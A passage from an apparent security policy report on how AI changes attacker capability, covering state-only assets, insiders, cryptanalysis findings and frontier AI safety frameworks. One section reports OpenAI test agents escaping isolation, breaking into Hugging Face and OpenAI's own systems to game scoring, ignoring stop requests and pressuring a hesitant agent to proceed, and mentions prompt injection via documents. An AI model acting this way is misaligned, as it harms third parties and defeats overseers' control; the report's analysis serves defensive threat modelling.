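|---|---|---|
| From using other people's tools (Tier I) to having one's own (Tier II) | FortiGate attacker, ransomware seller | Strong: investigators found that both depended on AI for their tools |
| To using undiscovered flaws (Tier III) | Activist, Chinese-speaking group | Moderate: the flaws were new, but the attackers' unaided skill is uncertain |
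| To working like a professional team (Tier IV) | Extortionist, Mexican intrusions | Partial: one person or a few people did a team's volume of work |
| To creating flaws in products, or combining hacking with a state's other powers (Tiers V and VI) | None | No case shows AI supplying this ability |

The FortiGate attacker did not fully complete even the first step, having custom tools but usually failing when exploiting a known flaw required any adaptation. TeamPCP's tampering with open-source software resembles a Tier V attack, but it is a far cheaper way to reach a product than altering it in a factory. SecurityWeek also does not report that AI gave the group the ability to do this.

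None of the weaker attackers got past strong defences. The intruder at the Mexican water utility did not get past a password page. A Russian-speaking criminal came closest to an AI developer's most valuable assets by trying to gain access to an unreleased Claude model. The criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to the model, all of which failed.

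AI has also not reliably helped attackers keep their operations secret. The FortiGate attacker left an entire operation on an open server, the attackers Unit 42 followed exposed their chat interface, and one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate revealed their own server's address and passwords. The scanner company should now expect a small criminal group to arrive with custom tools, and possibly with a zero-day. The company still has a good chance of noticing such a group inside its network if someone is watching and can respond within hours.

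## State capabilities that AI does not supply

No known case shows AI giving an attacker the capabilities of the Defense Science Board's top two tiers. RAND's study of AI model theft helps identify those capabilities. It lists 38 "attack vectors", or routes to a model's weights, and scores the feasibility of each at every operational capacity (OC) level. Eight are likely infeasible at OC1 to OC3, which range from amateurs to criminal syndicates and insiders. They are likely feasible at OC4, the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, or at OC5.

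The scores are rough averages of expert opinion from 2024. Each estimates the chance that the most capable attacker at a given level would succeed in a single operation against an ordinary technology company with basic security. The score also reflects whether the attacker would accept the risk and commit the resources. A low score can therefore mean that a criminal gang couldn't use a route or that it would choose not to, and AI could change that choice by reducing the resources required. The experts agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower levels.

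RAND associated several attack routes with states. It expected only a few capable states to be able to break the encryption schemes that other security depends on. It thought planting a backdoor, a deliberate flaw, in widely used technology was extremely difficult for everyone except a small number of states and a somewhat larger number of big technology companies. It also associated states with access to zero-days in bulk. Some of these routes depend mainly on difficult technical work, which AI may be able to do, while others depend on something the attacker owns or controls.

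### What a cyber force needs

Max Smeets, who studies military cyber operations, argues in *No Shortcuts* (2022) that a military cyber force needs people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. AI makes part of each cheaper.

| Element | What AI can make cheaper | What the attacker still has to get elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People | Programming, testing and much of the analysis | Someone to recruit an employee or enter a building |
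| Exploits | Finding flaws and turning them into working attacks | Flaws planted in products years ago |
| Tools | Custom malicious software | Rare equipment on which to test it |
| Infrastructure | Setting up and running rented servers | Taps on communications networks, and implants already inside targets |
| Organisation | Dividing up and tracking routine work | Legal authority, and the discipline to keep good tools in reserve |

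According to RAND, US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of implants in software and hardware. In 2015, North Korea was allegedly spending 10 to 20 percent of its military budget, or about $400 million to $800 million, on cyber operations. AI could now do much of the labour that this money paid for, but an attacker who starts today with the same AI as an intelligence service has none of the service's implants.

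### Assets that software cannot replace

A government can order companies to help it. RAND describes a Chinese law that requires people who find a zero-day to tell the state before telling the company responsible for the product. China reportedly uses some of these flaws in attacks. No AI system can give an attacker this legal power, but AI may be able to supply a large stock of zero-days, as the law does.

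The number of zero-days an attacker holds matters because a defender can put several barriers between an intruder and the most valuable files. RAND's benchmark for withstanding OC4 has four independent layers of security. If each zero-day has a 5 percent chance of defeating any given layer, an attacker with n zero-days can defeat a particular layer with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ and all four with probability (1 − 0.95ⁿ)⁴.

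| Zero-days held | Chance of defeating one layer | Chance of defeating all four |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 12 | 46% | 4% |
| 50 | 92% | 73% |

The Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to search network devices for flaws found about as many possible zero-days in a month as the middle row assumes. Not all of these would work, and flaws in one kind of device may be useless against other layers. Still, a large stock of zero-days is becoming a poor sign that an attacker is a state. The power to compel companies remains a good sign. A government can demand customers' data as well as flaws, and can order a company to keep quiet.

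Intercepting traffic requires access to the network that carries it. In 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine. According to RAND, the attacker produced false certificates that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranian users. AI might now help someone break into such a company, but a false certificate for Google fools only people whose connections the attacker can redirect. Redirecting connections on that scale requires control of part of the network they cross. A government can get that control by giving orders to a telephone company, while anyone else has to break into the company and risks losing access when its staff notice.

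The difficulty of gaining physical access varies widely. RAND describes how the CIA studied the signals that leaked from an Egyptian cipher machine, then picked them up with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy. AI could help interpret such recordings, but somebody has to get the office and install the microphones. Ordinary offices are much easier targets. A cleaner could plug in a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

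Computers with no internet connection fall somewhere between the two. RAND cites a study by the security company ESET that found 17 families of malware from a 15-year period, all designed to reach such computers by USB device and all with suspected links to states. Writing the malware is probably no longer the main obstacle. An attacker usually needs someone to carry an infected device to the computer, or has to wait for a mistake that connects it to the internet. One expert told RAND that isolated government networks had about 300 unintended communications with the internet a year. AI could watch for these mistakes cheaply, so attackers other than states may soon be able to use this route.

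States have also tampered with products before customers received them, as in Project GUNMAN. In Operation Rubicon, the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a maker of encryption devices, and weakened its products' encryption. AI could help an attacker design a flaw that inspectors would miss, but it would not give the attacker a factory or customers who trust the attacker's products. A private company can have both, so the asset is control over a product that the target will buy.

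Some access takes decades to build. TETRA is a radio standard used by police forces around the world, and its export version had a backdoor that limited the encryption key to 32 bits. A computer trying a million keys a second could test all 4.3 billion or so in about 72 minutes. The backdoor existed from 1995 but became public only in 2023, according to RAND, so anyone who knew about it could have listened for 28 years. An attacker who starts now cannot plant a flaw in radios that police bought long ago, however good its AI is. But the attacker may find a flaw that somebody else planted, and AI could make that search easier.

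Of the capabilities that might be exclusive to states, recruiting people is the least likely to qualify. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extended RAND's framework from weights to the techniques that AI companies use to build better models. Experts in the study rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible at every level from OC1 to OC5. The ratings may be somewhat lower for weights, because weights are harder to leak than a technique that an employee can give away in conversation. But money is often enough to recruit someone. Peter Williams, for example, sold his employer's exploits to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. A state has a few extra means of persuasion, such as threatening an employee's relatives at home, and can offer a recruit somewhere to flee.

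Governments can protect attackers from arrest because they control the police. Alexsey Belan, a Russian-speaking hacker wanted in the United States, was arrested in Europe in 2013 but escaped to Russia. A US indictment announced in 2017 accuses two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, of using him to break into Yahoo instead of detaining him. It alleges that the conspirators stole information from at least 500 million accounts. AI can help attackers hide their identity, but Belan's was already public, so he needed a government that would not hand him over.

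### Stolen, bought and borrowed capability

Other actors sometimes obtain capabilities that states developed. The NSA reportedly discovered EternalBlue, a Windows exploit, years before the flaw became public. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April 2017, and the WannaCry ransomware used it the following month. WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, by RAND's count.

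WannaCry is weak evidence that criminals can acquire a state's weapons, though it is often cited for that. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for the attack, so the exploit probably passed from one state to another. Microsoft had also released a fix two months earlier, so the exploit was useful only against the many owners who had not installed it. RAND gives another example of states obtaining each other's tools. A Chinese group acquired an NSA exploit known as EpMe and used it at least four years before its discovery.

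Those who obtained the tools in either leak did not get the NSA's other assets, such as its staff or its access to communications networks. AI makes leaked tools more dangerous, but only in a limited way, because a system that can write exploits can probably also repair one that has stopped working.

Commercial spyware is stronger evidence that the best exploits don't belong only to states. According to RAND, the private company NSO Group developed an attack on Apple's iMessage that for years let its clients run malicious software on any iPhone without the owner knowing. NSO did this before AI could help much with such work, which shows that a well-funded private team could already match an intelligence service at building exploits. NSO says it sells only to governments, so the "state" label still described its customers reasonably well. But that depended on NSO's choice of customers and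 on Israeli export controls, either of which could change without any advance in technology.

Governments can also lend capability to outside groups. The FSB officers in the Yahoo case allegedly protected Belan at home and gave him information that would help him avoid detection by foreign police. He allegedly also used his access to make money for himself. Calling him a criminal would have been accurate, but it would have left out the FSB's alleged support, which was the most important thing about his position.

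An agency can easily give a proxy an exploit or choose not to pursue it. It is much less likely to let a criminal group operate its network taps, although it could pass on a particular password or message it had intercepted. The scanner company can't tell which kind of help a group has, so if its threat assessment includes a group that might have government backing, it should list the assets a government would plausibly lend to help steal scanner designs. That list should include exploits and protection from arrest, but almost certainly not a secretly owned manufacturer.

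### Code-breaking without a state

Cryptanalysis, or finding weaknesses in encryption, seems more likely than any other top-level capability to become available to non-state actors, because it needs mathematicians and computers but no customs post or embassy office.

States once had a long lead over public researchers in code-breaking. Researchers publicly described a technique called differential cryptanalysis in the late 1980s. According to RAND, the NSA already knew about it by 1974, but so did IBM, so the knowledge was not exclusive to the state. The NSA used it to strengthen the Data Encryption Standard, a widely used cipher, without telling the public why.

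The lead was less clear by the time of Flame, the virus that the Defense Science Board put in Tier IV. Flame's operators exploited a weakness in MD5, a method for producing short fingerprints of files, to forge a certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft. The forgery came to light in 2012, but academics had shown in 2008 that MD5's weakness allowed a similar attack. By then, Flame's operators differed from open researchers mainly in their willingness to use the attack.

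AI companies began publishing results of their own in July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other works on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, that has fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. Green's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack is easy to verify because the code runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, and anyone can check whether it recovers the keys. Verifying the AES result takes more expert attention.

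In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) then announced more serious findings. Researchers at each company were testing unreleased models when they independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. Because these flaws are mathematical, a software update that keeps the same method cannot remove them. They do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods that NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. Both have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

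The statement does not name the affected methods. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed on the matter and told people to assume that the statement covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). These two families protect a large share of web connections and digital signatures.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies have not broken this encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. There is a large gap between a weakness and a usable attack, and outsiders cannot judge how large without the details. But Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve.

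The discoveries show that finding such weaknesses no longer requires an intelligence agency, but not that an ordinary criminal can do it. The companies that found them have some of the world's best models and a great deal of computing power, so their resources are much closer to those of RAND's "leading cyber-capable institutions" than to a gang's. Open-weight models have recently been about half a year behind closed ones at hacking. Nobody has published a comparable figure for cryptanalysis, where the lag could be longer if the work also needs enormous amounts of computing.

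An attacker who could break the encryption would also need something to decrypt. The NSA warned on 2 December that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they have the means. A state that has recorded traffic for years would gain far more from a new way to break the encryption than a gang that has recorded nothing. This advantage does not apply to every use of cryptography. Bitcoin relies on digital signatures, and many of the public keys for checking them are visible to everyone, so a thief who could work out the matching private keys could spend other people's money without intercepting any messages.

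The American government responded by using its influence over the companies. Reuters' sources say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Anthropic paused in October, according to one source, and Google's work nearly stopped in November. VandeHei is less certain that every company complied. The joint statement does not announce a pause, and in it the companies endorse cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

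The Jerusalem Post reports that the NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances for this work and a first look at any significant finding. It is not clear whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. A first look would partly resemble the Chinese law on zero-days, because a codebreaking agency would learn of weaknesses before most of the people who depend on the encryption. The government could get this early knowledge even if it is no longer the first to find the weaknesses.

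### Naming the asset

An engineer cannot infer from the word "state" which of these assets an attacker has. A government's legal power is strongest in its own territory, so an intelligence service might be able to compel one of the scanner company's suppliers but have to break into another. RAND therefore warns that AI companies will find it significantly harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have used state power against targets at home.

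| Asset | Who else might have it | What the scanner company could write |
|---|---|---|
| Power to compel companies | Almost nobody | The attacker can force our hosting company to hand over anything it can read |
| Interception across a network | Telecoms companies and those who hack them | The attacker can record and redirect all traffic between our offices |
| Control over a product | Large manufacturers and software companies | The attacker can alter one product we buy before it arrives |
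| Long-standing access | Anyone who finds an old implant or backdoor | The attacker was inside one of our systems before we started watching |
| Physical access | Criminals and hired helpers | The attacker can spend an hour alone in an ordinary office |
| Protection from arrest | Criminals whom a government shelters or ignores | The attacker will not stop because we have identified it |
| Cryptanalysis | AI companies, and perhaps others later | The attacker can break RSA and elliptic curves within the life of the product |

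Legal compulsion is the capability most closely tied to states, followed by interception on a national scale. Protection from arrest also depends on a government, but the person protected may be a criminal. For the other assets, "state" is at best a reasonable guess about who has them, and that guess has become much less reliable for cryptanalysis in the past year.

Each entry in the right-hand column leads to a design decision. If the hosting company might have to hand over data, the scanner company should encrypt its files with keys the host never holds. If an attacker can record traffic now and break RSA later, designs that must stay secret for ten years need post-quantum encryption today. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, so a gateway the scanner company expects to use for five years should support it from the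 start.

"State" still belongs in the threat assessment because a government can combine several assets in one operation. An attacker who can compel the hosting company can probably also record the traffic, and may have an insider as well. The defending company should therefore test its defences against plausible combinations of these assets, though it may find that it cannot afford to stop some of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly conclude that some measures in the two highest levels of protection for AI companies' techniques might be impossible without a government's help.

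## Insiders and AI agents: access as a separate attribute

An employee who can already open the files needs very little of the money, staff or skill that threat scales measure. The word "insider" describes where an attacker starts but gives almost no information about what they can do from there. Scales based on resources still have to assign insiders a level, and AI agents working inside a company's systems now create the same problem.

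### What an insider has

The IAEA has a separate guide to insiders at nuclear sites, revised in 2020. It lists three advantages that insiders can have over outsiders: access (permission to enter a place or use a system), authority (the power to approve things or give instructions), and knowledge of the site, its routines and its defences.

Different people often hold these advantages. At the scanner company, a cleaner has access to the design office but no authority over anyone in it. The finance director can approve a payment to a new supplier but can't open the design server. An engineer who left last month, and whose account is now closed, has neither access nor authority but still knows which server holds the designs and who checks its logs.

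The IAEA guide also sorts insiders by what they are prepared to do. Passive insiders only supply information, while active ones take part, and some of those will use violence. Unwitting insiders don't know that somebody is exploiting them. None of these categories measures skill, so each could include both expert programmers and people with little technical ability.

### Why RAND puts insiders beside crime syndicates

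RAND's OC3 covers two kinds of attacker. One is a well-funded team of ten professionals with no existing access to the target. The other is an insider with far less money and expertise but significant access, such as a senior member of the research team.

RAND groups them because defending robustly against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures overlap only in part. Its benchmark for SL3, the matching level of protection, includes the measures needed against both. This makes practical sense because limiting what staff can copy also limits what an outsider can copy after taking over an employee's account.

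The grouping is based on the cost of defence, but a reader could easily mistake it for a description of the attackers. RAND defines each level to include the capacities of those below it, yet an angry researcher with $500 and no hacking experience is in OC3, above a skilled professional hacker in OC2. A company that meets SL2 can stop most opportunistic attacks by that hacker and still lose its model weights to the researcher. RAND explicitly leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model and calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Some AI developers also exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers they commit to withstanding.

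RAND's feasibility scores for OC3 have a related problem. Each score represents the most capable attacker at that level, so a reader who sees a high score can't tell whether to worry about the syndicate or the researcher.

### When an outside group recruits an insider

The syndicate in OC3 starts without access and the insider lacks resources, but an outside group can pay an insider and have both access and resources. RAND covers recruitment by listing bribery, extortion and getting a candidate hired as attack routes. However, it scores each route separately and says these scores do not capture attackers' ability to combine routes. Its experts accounted for combinations only informally, when they advised on the levels of protection.

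A calculation shows why the combination matters. RAND's SL3 benchmark has two independent layers of security. Suppose each zero-day has a 5 percent chance of defeating any given layer, as in the earlier four-layer example, and the insider's access gets the group through one layer.

| Zero-days held | Chance of defeating both layers without an insider | Chance with an insider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
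| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 12 | 21% | 46% |
| 50 | 85% | 92% |

An insider makes the group with two zero-days about ten times as likely to succeed, but hardly helps the group with fifty. Weak groups therefore have the most to gain from recruiting one. The top row also covers an insider acting alone with no technical skill. If an AI system finds twelve usable zero-days for that person, the chance of success rises from zero to 46 percent. An outsider with the same AI system would have a 21 percent chance.

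Four people or groups who might want the scanner designs show how access and resources vary independently.

| | Few resources | Large resources |
|---|---|---|
| No access at the start | A student with $500 and an AI subscription | A ten-person criminal group with $1 million |
| Can open the design server | An engineer who is about to leave | The same criminal group after paying the engineer |

RAND's scale would put the student in OC1 and the other three in OC3, but the company needs different defences against each of the three. Installing updates promptly and protecting the gateway well help against the criminal group but do nothing about the engineer, who doesn't need to break in. Requiring a second person to approve large downloads helps against the engineer. If the group pays the engineer, the company needs both kinds of defence, and has to consider whether the group could use a zero-day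 to forge the second approval.

AI mainly moves attackers from left to right in this table, because it supplies skill and labour. It can also help them move down by tricking an employee into giving up a password. A stolen password provides access, but much less of the authority and knowledge that came with the employee's job.

### Agents that attacked without orders

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, without being told to. The most detailed outside account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

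The agents were attempting a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Some of the exercises were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the exercises the agents discussed among themselves.

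They held these discussions on a message board that agents had improvised on a shared internal system. METR found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there in under a week, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They used login details that people had exposed online and previously unknown flaws. By OpenAI's account, the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers. They went from a foothold on one server to control over parts of several server clusters in less than 13 hours.

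The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face to improve their scores. They had quickly worked out how to produce the answers to their exercises, but expected the scoring system to reject answers obtained by cheating. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to the search for answers, though it agrees that worries about scoring kept many agents going. In fact, OpenAI's scoring system did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

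Agents also attacked OpenAI itself. From 13 to 19 July, they worked their way into its internal networks and gained full administrator access to a group of research computers. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to a system OpenAI had been trying to protect. In attacks of this kind, later agents can build on the progress of agents that have stopped running.

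The evidence for the attack on Hugging Face is unusually good, because METR had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. But OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine, and OpenAI could remove confidential details. METR also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material, and those agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The later actions against OpenAI's own computers were outside METR's remit, so the evidence for them is OpenAI's own account.

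### Insiders at one company, outsiders at another

These agents were insiders to OpenAI because they started on its computers with permission to install software, which they used to reach things the permission was never meant to cover. They were outsiders to Hugging Face, where they had no special access. The same attacker therefore belongs in a different row of the access table depending on who is defending. This is also true of an employee who attacks a supplier, but a label such as "insider" doesn't specify whose systems the person is inside.

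Hugging Face would also have struggled to predict the attack by thinking about motives, because it had no reason to list a better score on another company's test among an intruder's possible goals. The IAEA's method for nuclear sites cautiously allows assessors to exclude attackers without a plausible motive, and an assessor who did so would have excluded this attacker.

NIST's broader term "threat source" comes closer, because it also covers unintended harm. But these agents adapted to defences much as a human attacker would. OpenAI closed their earlier routes to the internet on 5 and 6 July, and by 8 July agents had found another.

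RAND's measures give conflicting answers for the attack on Hugging Face.

| Measure | What the agents had | Level it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | About 700 agents | Between OC4 (100 people) and OC5 (1,000 people) |
| Time | A few days | OC1 |
| Budget | None set aside for an attack | None |
| Skill | Able to find and use several zero-days | OC3 or higher |
| Starting access | None at Hugging Face | Any level for outsiders |

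The headcount is misleading because an agent is not equivalent to a trained person. Many of the 700 agents repeated each other's work, and OpenAI describes agents getting in one another's way and ignoring requests to stop. The budget is harder to correct. OpenAI paid for all the computing in order to run an evaluation, and it has not published how much computing each agent could use. Even an exact figure for the cost of the test would not show what someone else would have to spend to repeat the attack.

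A list of attributes works much better. If the scanner company uses AI agents in its own design work, it could write: "The attacker starts with the access we give our agents. It can find and use zero-days. It works for a week without human direction, in as many copies as we run, and the copies share what they learn." To describe a criminal who uses the same model from outside, the company would change the first sentence and replace "as many copies as we run" with the number the criminal could afford.

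### Copies that agree and agents that take orders

The number of copies matters partly because copies of one model tend to behave alike. METR looked at 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90 percent of them joined it. That is a much higher share than a person could expect when recruiting colleagues into a crime.

This weakens the rule that two people must approve a sensitive action, which RAND includes among its SL3 measures. The rule works because two employees are unlikely to be dishonest at the same time. If each has a 1 percent chance of approving a theft, and their decisions are independent, the chance that both approve is 0.01 percent. Suppose two copies of a model replace the employees, each with the same 1 percent chance, and the second approves nine out of ten thefts that the first approves. The chance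 that both approve rises to 0.9 percent, ninety times as high. A company that lets AI agents approve requests should therefore have a person or a quite different model give the second approval.

Agents may also be easy to recruit. OpenAI reports that they did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. This resembles recruiting an insider, except that the recruiter had nothing to offer and needed only to send a message. An outside criminal might try the same thing by hiding instructions in a document that a company's agent has to read. An agent that followed them would be close to the IAEA's unwitting insider.

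### Whether AI systems need a category

The established lists of attackers do not yet include AI systems. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted RAND's five levels in 2026, the examples of attackers still included hobbyists, criminals, employees and states, but no AI system. NIST's types of adversary are all people or organisations. STIX's standard list of threat actors has no entry for an AI system either, although analysts can add their own entries.

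OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of autonomous agents attacking without authorisation. It advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. Yet it mostly warns about future human attackers who will use groups of agents. That is probably the more common danger, but the warning leaves out attacks with no human attacker, such as the one that had just happened.

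The case was not entirely isolated. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. A reasonable argument for adding "AI system acting without orders" to the lists is that people who work through a list tend to consider only what is on it. The entry would prompt a company to ask what its own agents can reach.

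An "AI agent" category would be too broad to tell the company how to protect itself, because it could cover both a program that can read one folder and summarise it and hundreds of copies of a model that can find zero-days. The company would still have to write down the access, authority and knowledge it has given each agent, as it should for a contractor. Unlike a contractor's skill, an agent's skill can change overnight when the supplier replaces the model, so the company should reconsider the agent's access at each replacement.

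## How AI developers and regulators specify the attacker

Companies that train leading AI models have to decide which attackers to protect the model weights against. Most publish that decision in a safety framework, a policy for handling the severe risks their models could pose. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, counts eleven such policies that cover the security of model weights.

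The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but lawmakers now build on them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) explains that California requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which obliges them to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. If a framework describes the attacker vaguely, the developer's legal duty can therefore be vague too.

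### The wording of five documents

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, had the longest list of attackers. Its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope were hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause), criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that used broad, untargeted techniques.

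In specifying the attacker, Anthropic excluded state programmes that targeted it specifically and about ten other groups that had state-level resources or backing and could develop new attacks using zero-days. It expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm.

A footnote then excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who had continuing access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. This definition depends only on access, so a researcher with no hacking ability could count as sophisticated. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) calls the wider exclusion a minor revision.

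Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat it had in mind required many people to have access to an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely through a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, than through theft. But an employee who posted the weights online would also give everyone an unguarded copy, so the argument holds only if such a leak is very unlikely.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has no such list. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and sets out what a developer of more dangerous models should be able to argue. If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, the developer's argument has to cover well-resourced attackers, which probably means security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. If a model could automate the work of top research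 teams, the argument also has to cover attackers backed by leading states and insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive.

Anthropic recommends these standards for the whole industry but does not commit to meeting them on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's main reason as a collective action problem, in which a developer that slowed down to add protections could fall behind less careful rivals.

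Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, adopts the goals and principles of RAND's security levels but not RAND's lists of specific measures. For models that could seriously help with weapons, hacking or mass manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. RAND put both kinds of attacker in OC3. Google DeepMind does not define how capable an attacker the extra measures must stop. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the higher standard but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

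Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, lists security practices, such as limiting access and watching for intruders around the clock, and describes the attackers only as "external and internal adversaries". It sets no security standard for models with "Critical" capabilities, the highest level, and requires OpenAI to halt development of such models until the company has specified one.

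eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version and had paused its largest planned training run of one kind. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, which OpenAI said required stronger safeguards.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, largely lets developers choose which attackers to defend against. Each company that signs sets a "security goal" naming the threat actors its measures should stop. The goal must include insiders, non-state outsiders, and any other attackers the company expects, and it must reflect the current and expected capabilities of the company's models.

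The Code exempts a model from these security duties if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Open-weight models have recently been about half a year behind the best closed ones, so a leading model could qualify within a year of its release.

| Document | Actors named | Capability terms | Exclusions | How compliance is judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 (since replaced) | Seven groups, from hacktivists to state programmes | New attack chains, zero-days, state-level resources | Targeted state attacks, about ten other groups, insiders who can reach the weights | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide, after audits and independent tests |
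| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Individuals, small teams, well-resourced teams, states, insiders | Roughly RAND's SL4 for the most dangerous models | Organisations bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime | The same two people decide; outsiders review some risk reports |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, for level 2+ | Goals of RAND's SL2 to SL4 | No added measures aimed at states, for level 2+ | An internal body decides |
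| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | External and internal adversaries | None for the attacker | None stated | Leadership decides, with advice from an internal group; the board can reverse it |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Insiders, non-state outsiders, other expected attackers | Left to the developer | Models weaker than a downloadable one | Developer submits its framework to the AI Office |

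In all four company documents, the company both chooses the attacker and decides whether it has done enough. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks from 2025 or earlier against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18 percent. They also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

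### When attackers improve and the wording stays the same

A requirement can specify the attacker by type or by level of capability, and AI affects these two kinds of requirement differently. Suppose a developer faces 100 criminal groups and five state agencies. The size of an attack is the hours of expert work it takes, whether people or AI do the work. At first, no criminal group can put more than 1,000 hours into an attack, while each agency can put in far more than 5,000. The developer's defences stop any attack of up to 1,000 hours.

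AI then raises 40 of the criminal groups above 1,000 hours, and the strongest reaches 5,000. Suppose each group that can get past the defences has an independent 1 percent chance of stealing the weights in a given year.

| | Before AI | After AI, same defences | After AI, defences raised to 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that can get through | 5 | 45 | 5 |
| Chance of theft in a year | 4.9% | 36.4% | 4.9% |
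| Rule: "withstand criminal groups" | Met | Broken | Met |
| Rule: "withstand attacks of up to 1,000 hours" | Met | Met | Exceeded |

In the middle column, the developer has changed nothing. If the rule specifies criminal groups, the developer is now breaking it, perhaps without knowing it, and can either spend more on security or let its protection fall behind. If the rule specifies 1,000 hours, the developer still complies, but the rule now allows more than seven times the risk.

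As attackers become more capable, a rule that names an actor, such as criminal groups, becomes stricter without anyone rewriting it. This keeps the risk steady if the developer really follows the rule, but the cost of compliance rises. A rule that names a capability keeps the cost steadier while letting the risk rise. The advantage of naming an actor depends on somebody checking what criminal groups can now do. Otherwise, a developer can keep claiming compliance based on what those groups could do last year. A capability rule needs rewriting, but a regulator can tell when by estimating how many groups can exceed the capability it names.

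Anthropic's 2025 list of attacker categories included "hacktivists." In September 2026, Anthropic judged that a hacktivist had kept up a campaign that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. The category therefore covered stronger attackers by then than when Anthropic wrote the list.

The exclusion of "~10" groups is even harder to apply. If an eleventh group obtained state-level resources and learned to build attacks from zero-days, it would fit the description but exceed the number. An activist who could build such attacks with an AI subscription would remain in scope because they would lack state-level resources. The policy would then have required Anthropic to withstand the activist's zero-day attacks, even though it excluded the groups most likely to have zero-days when Anthropic wrote it.

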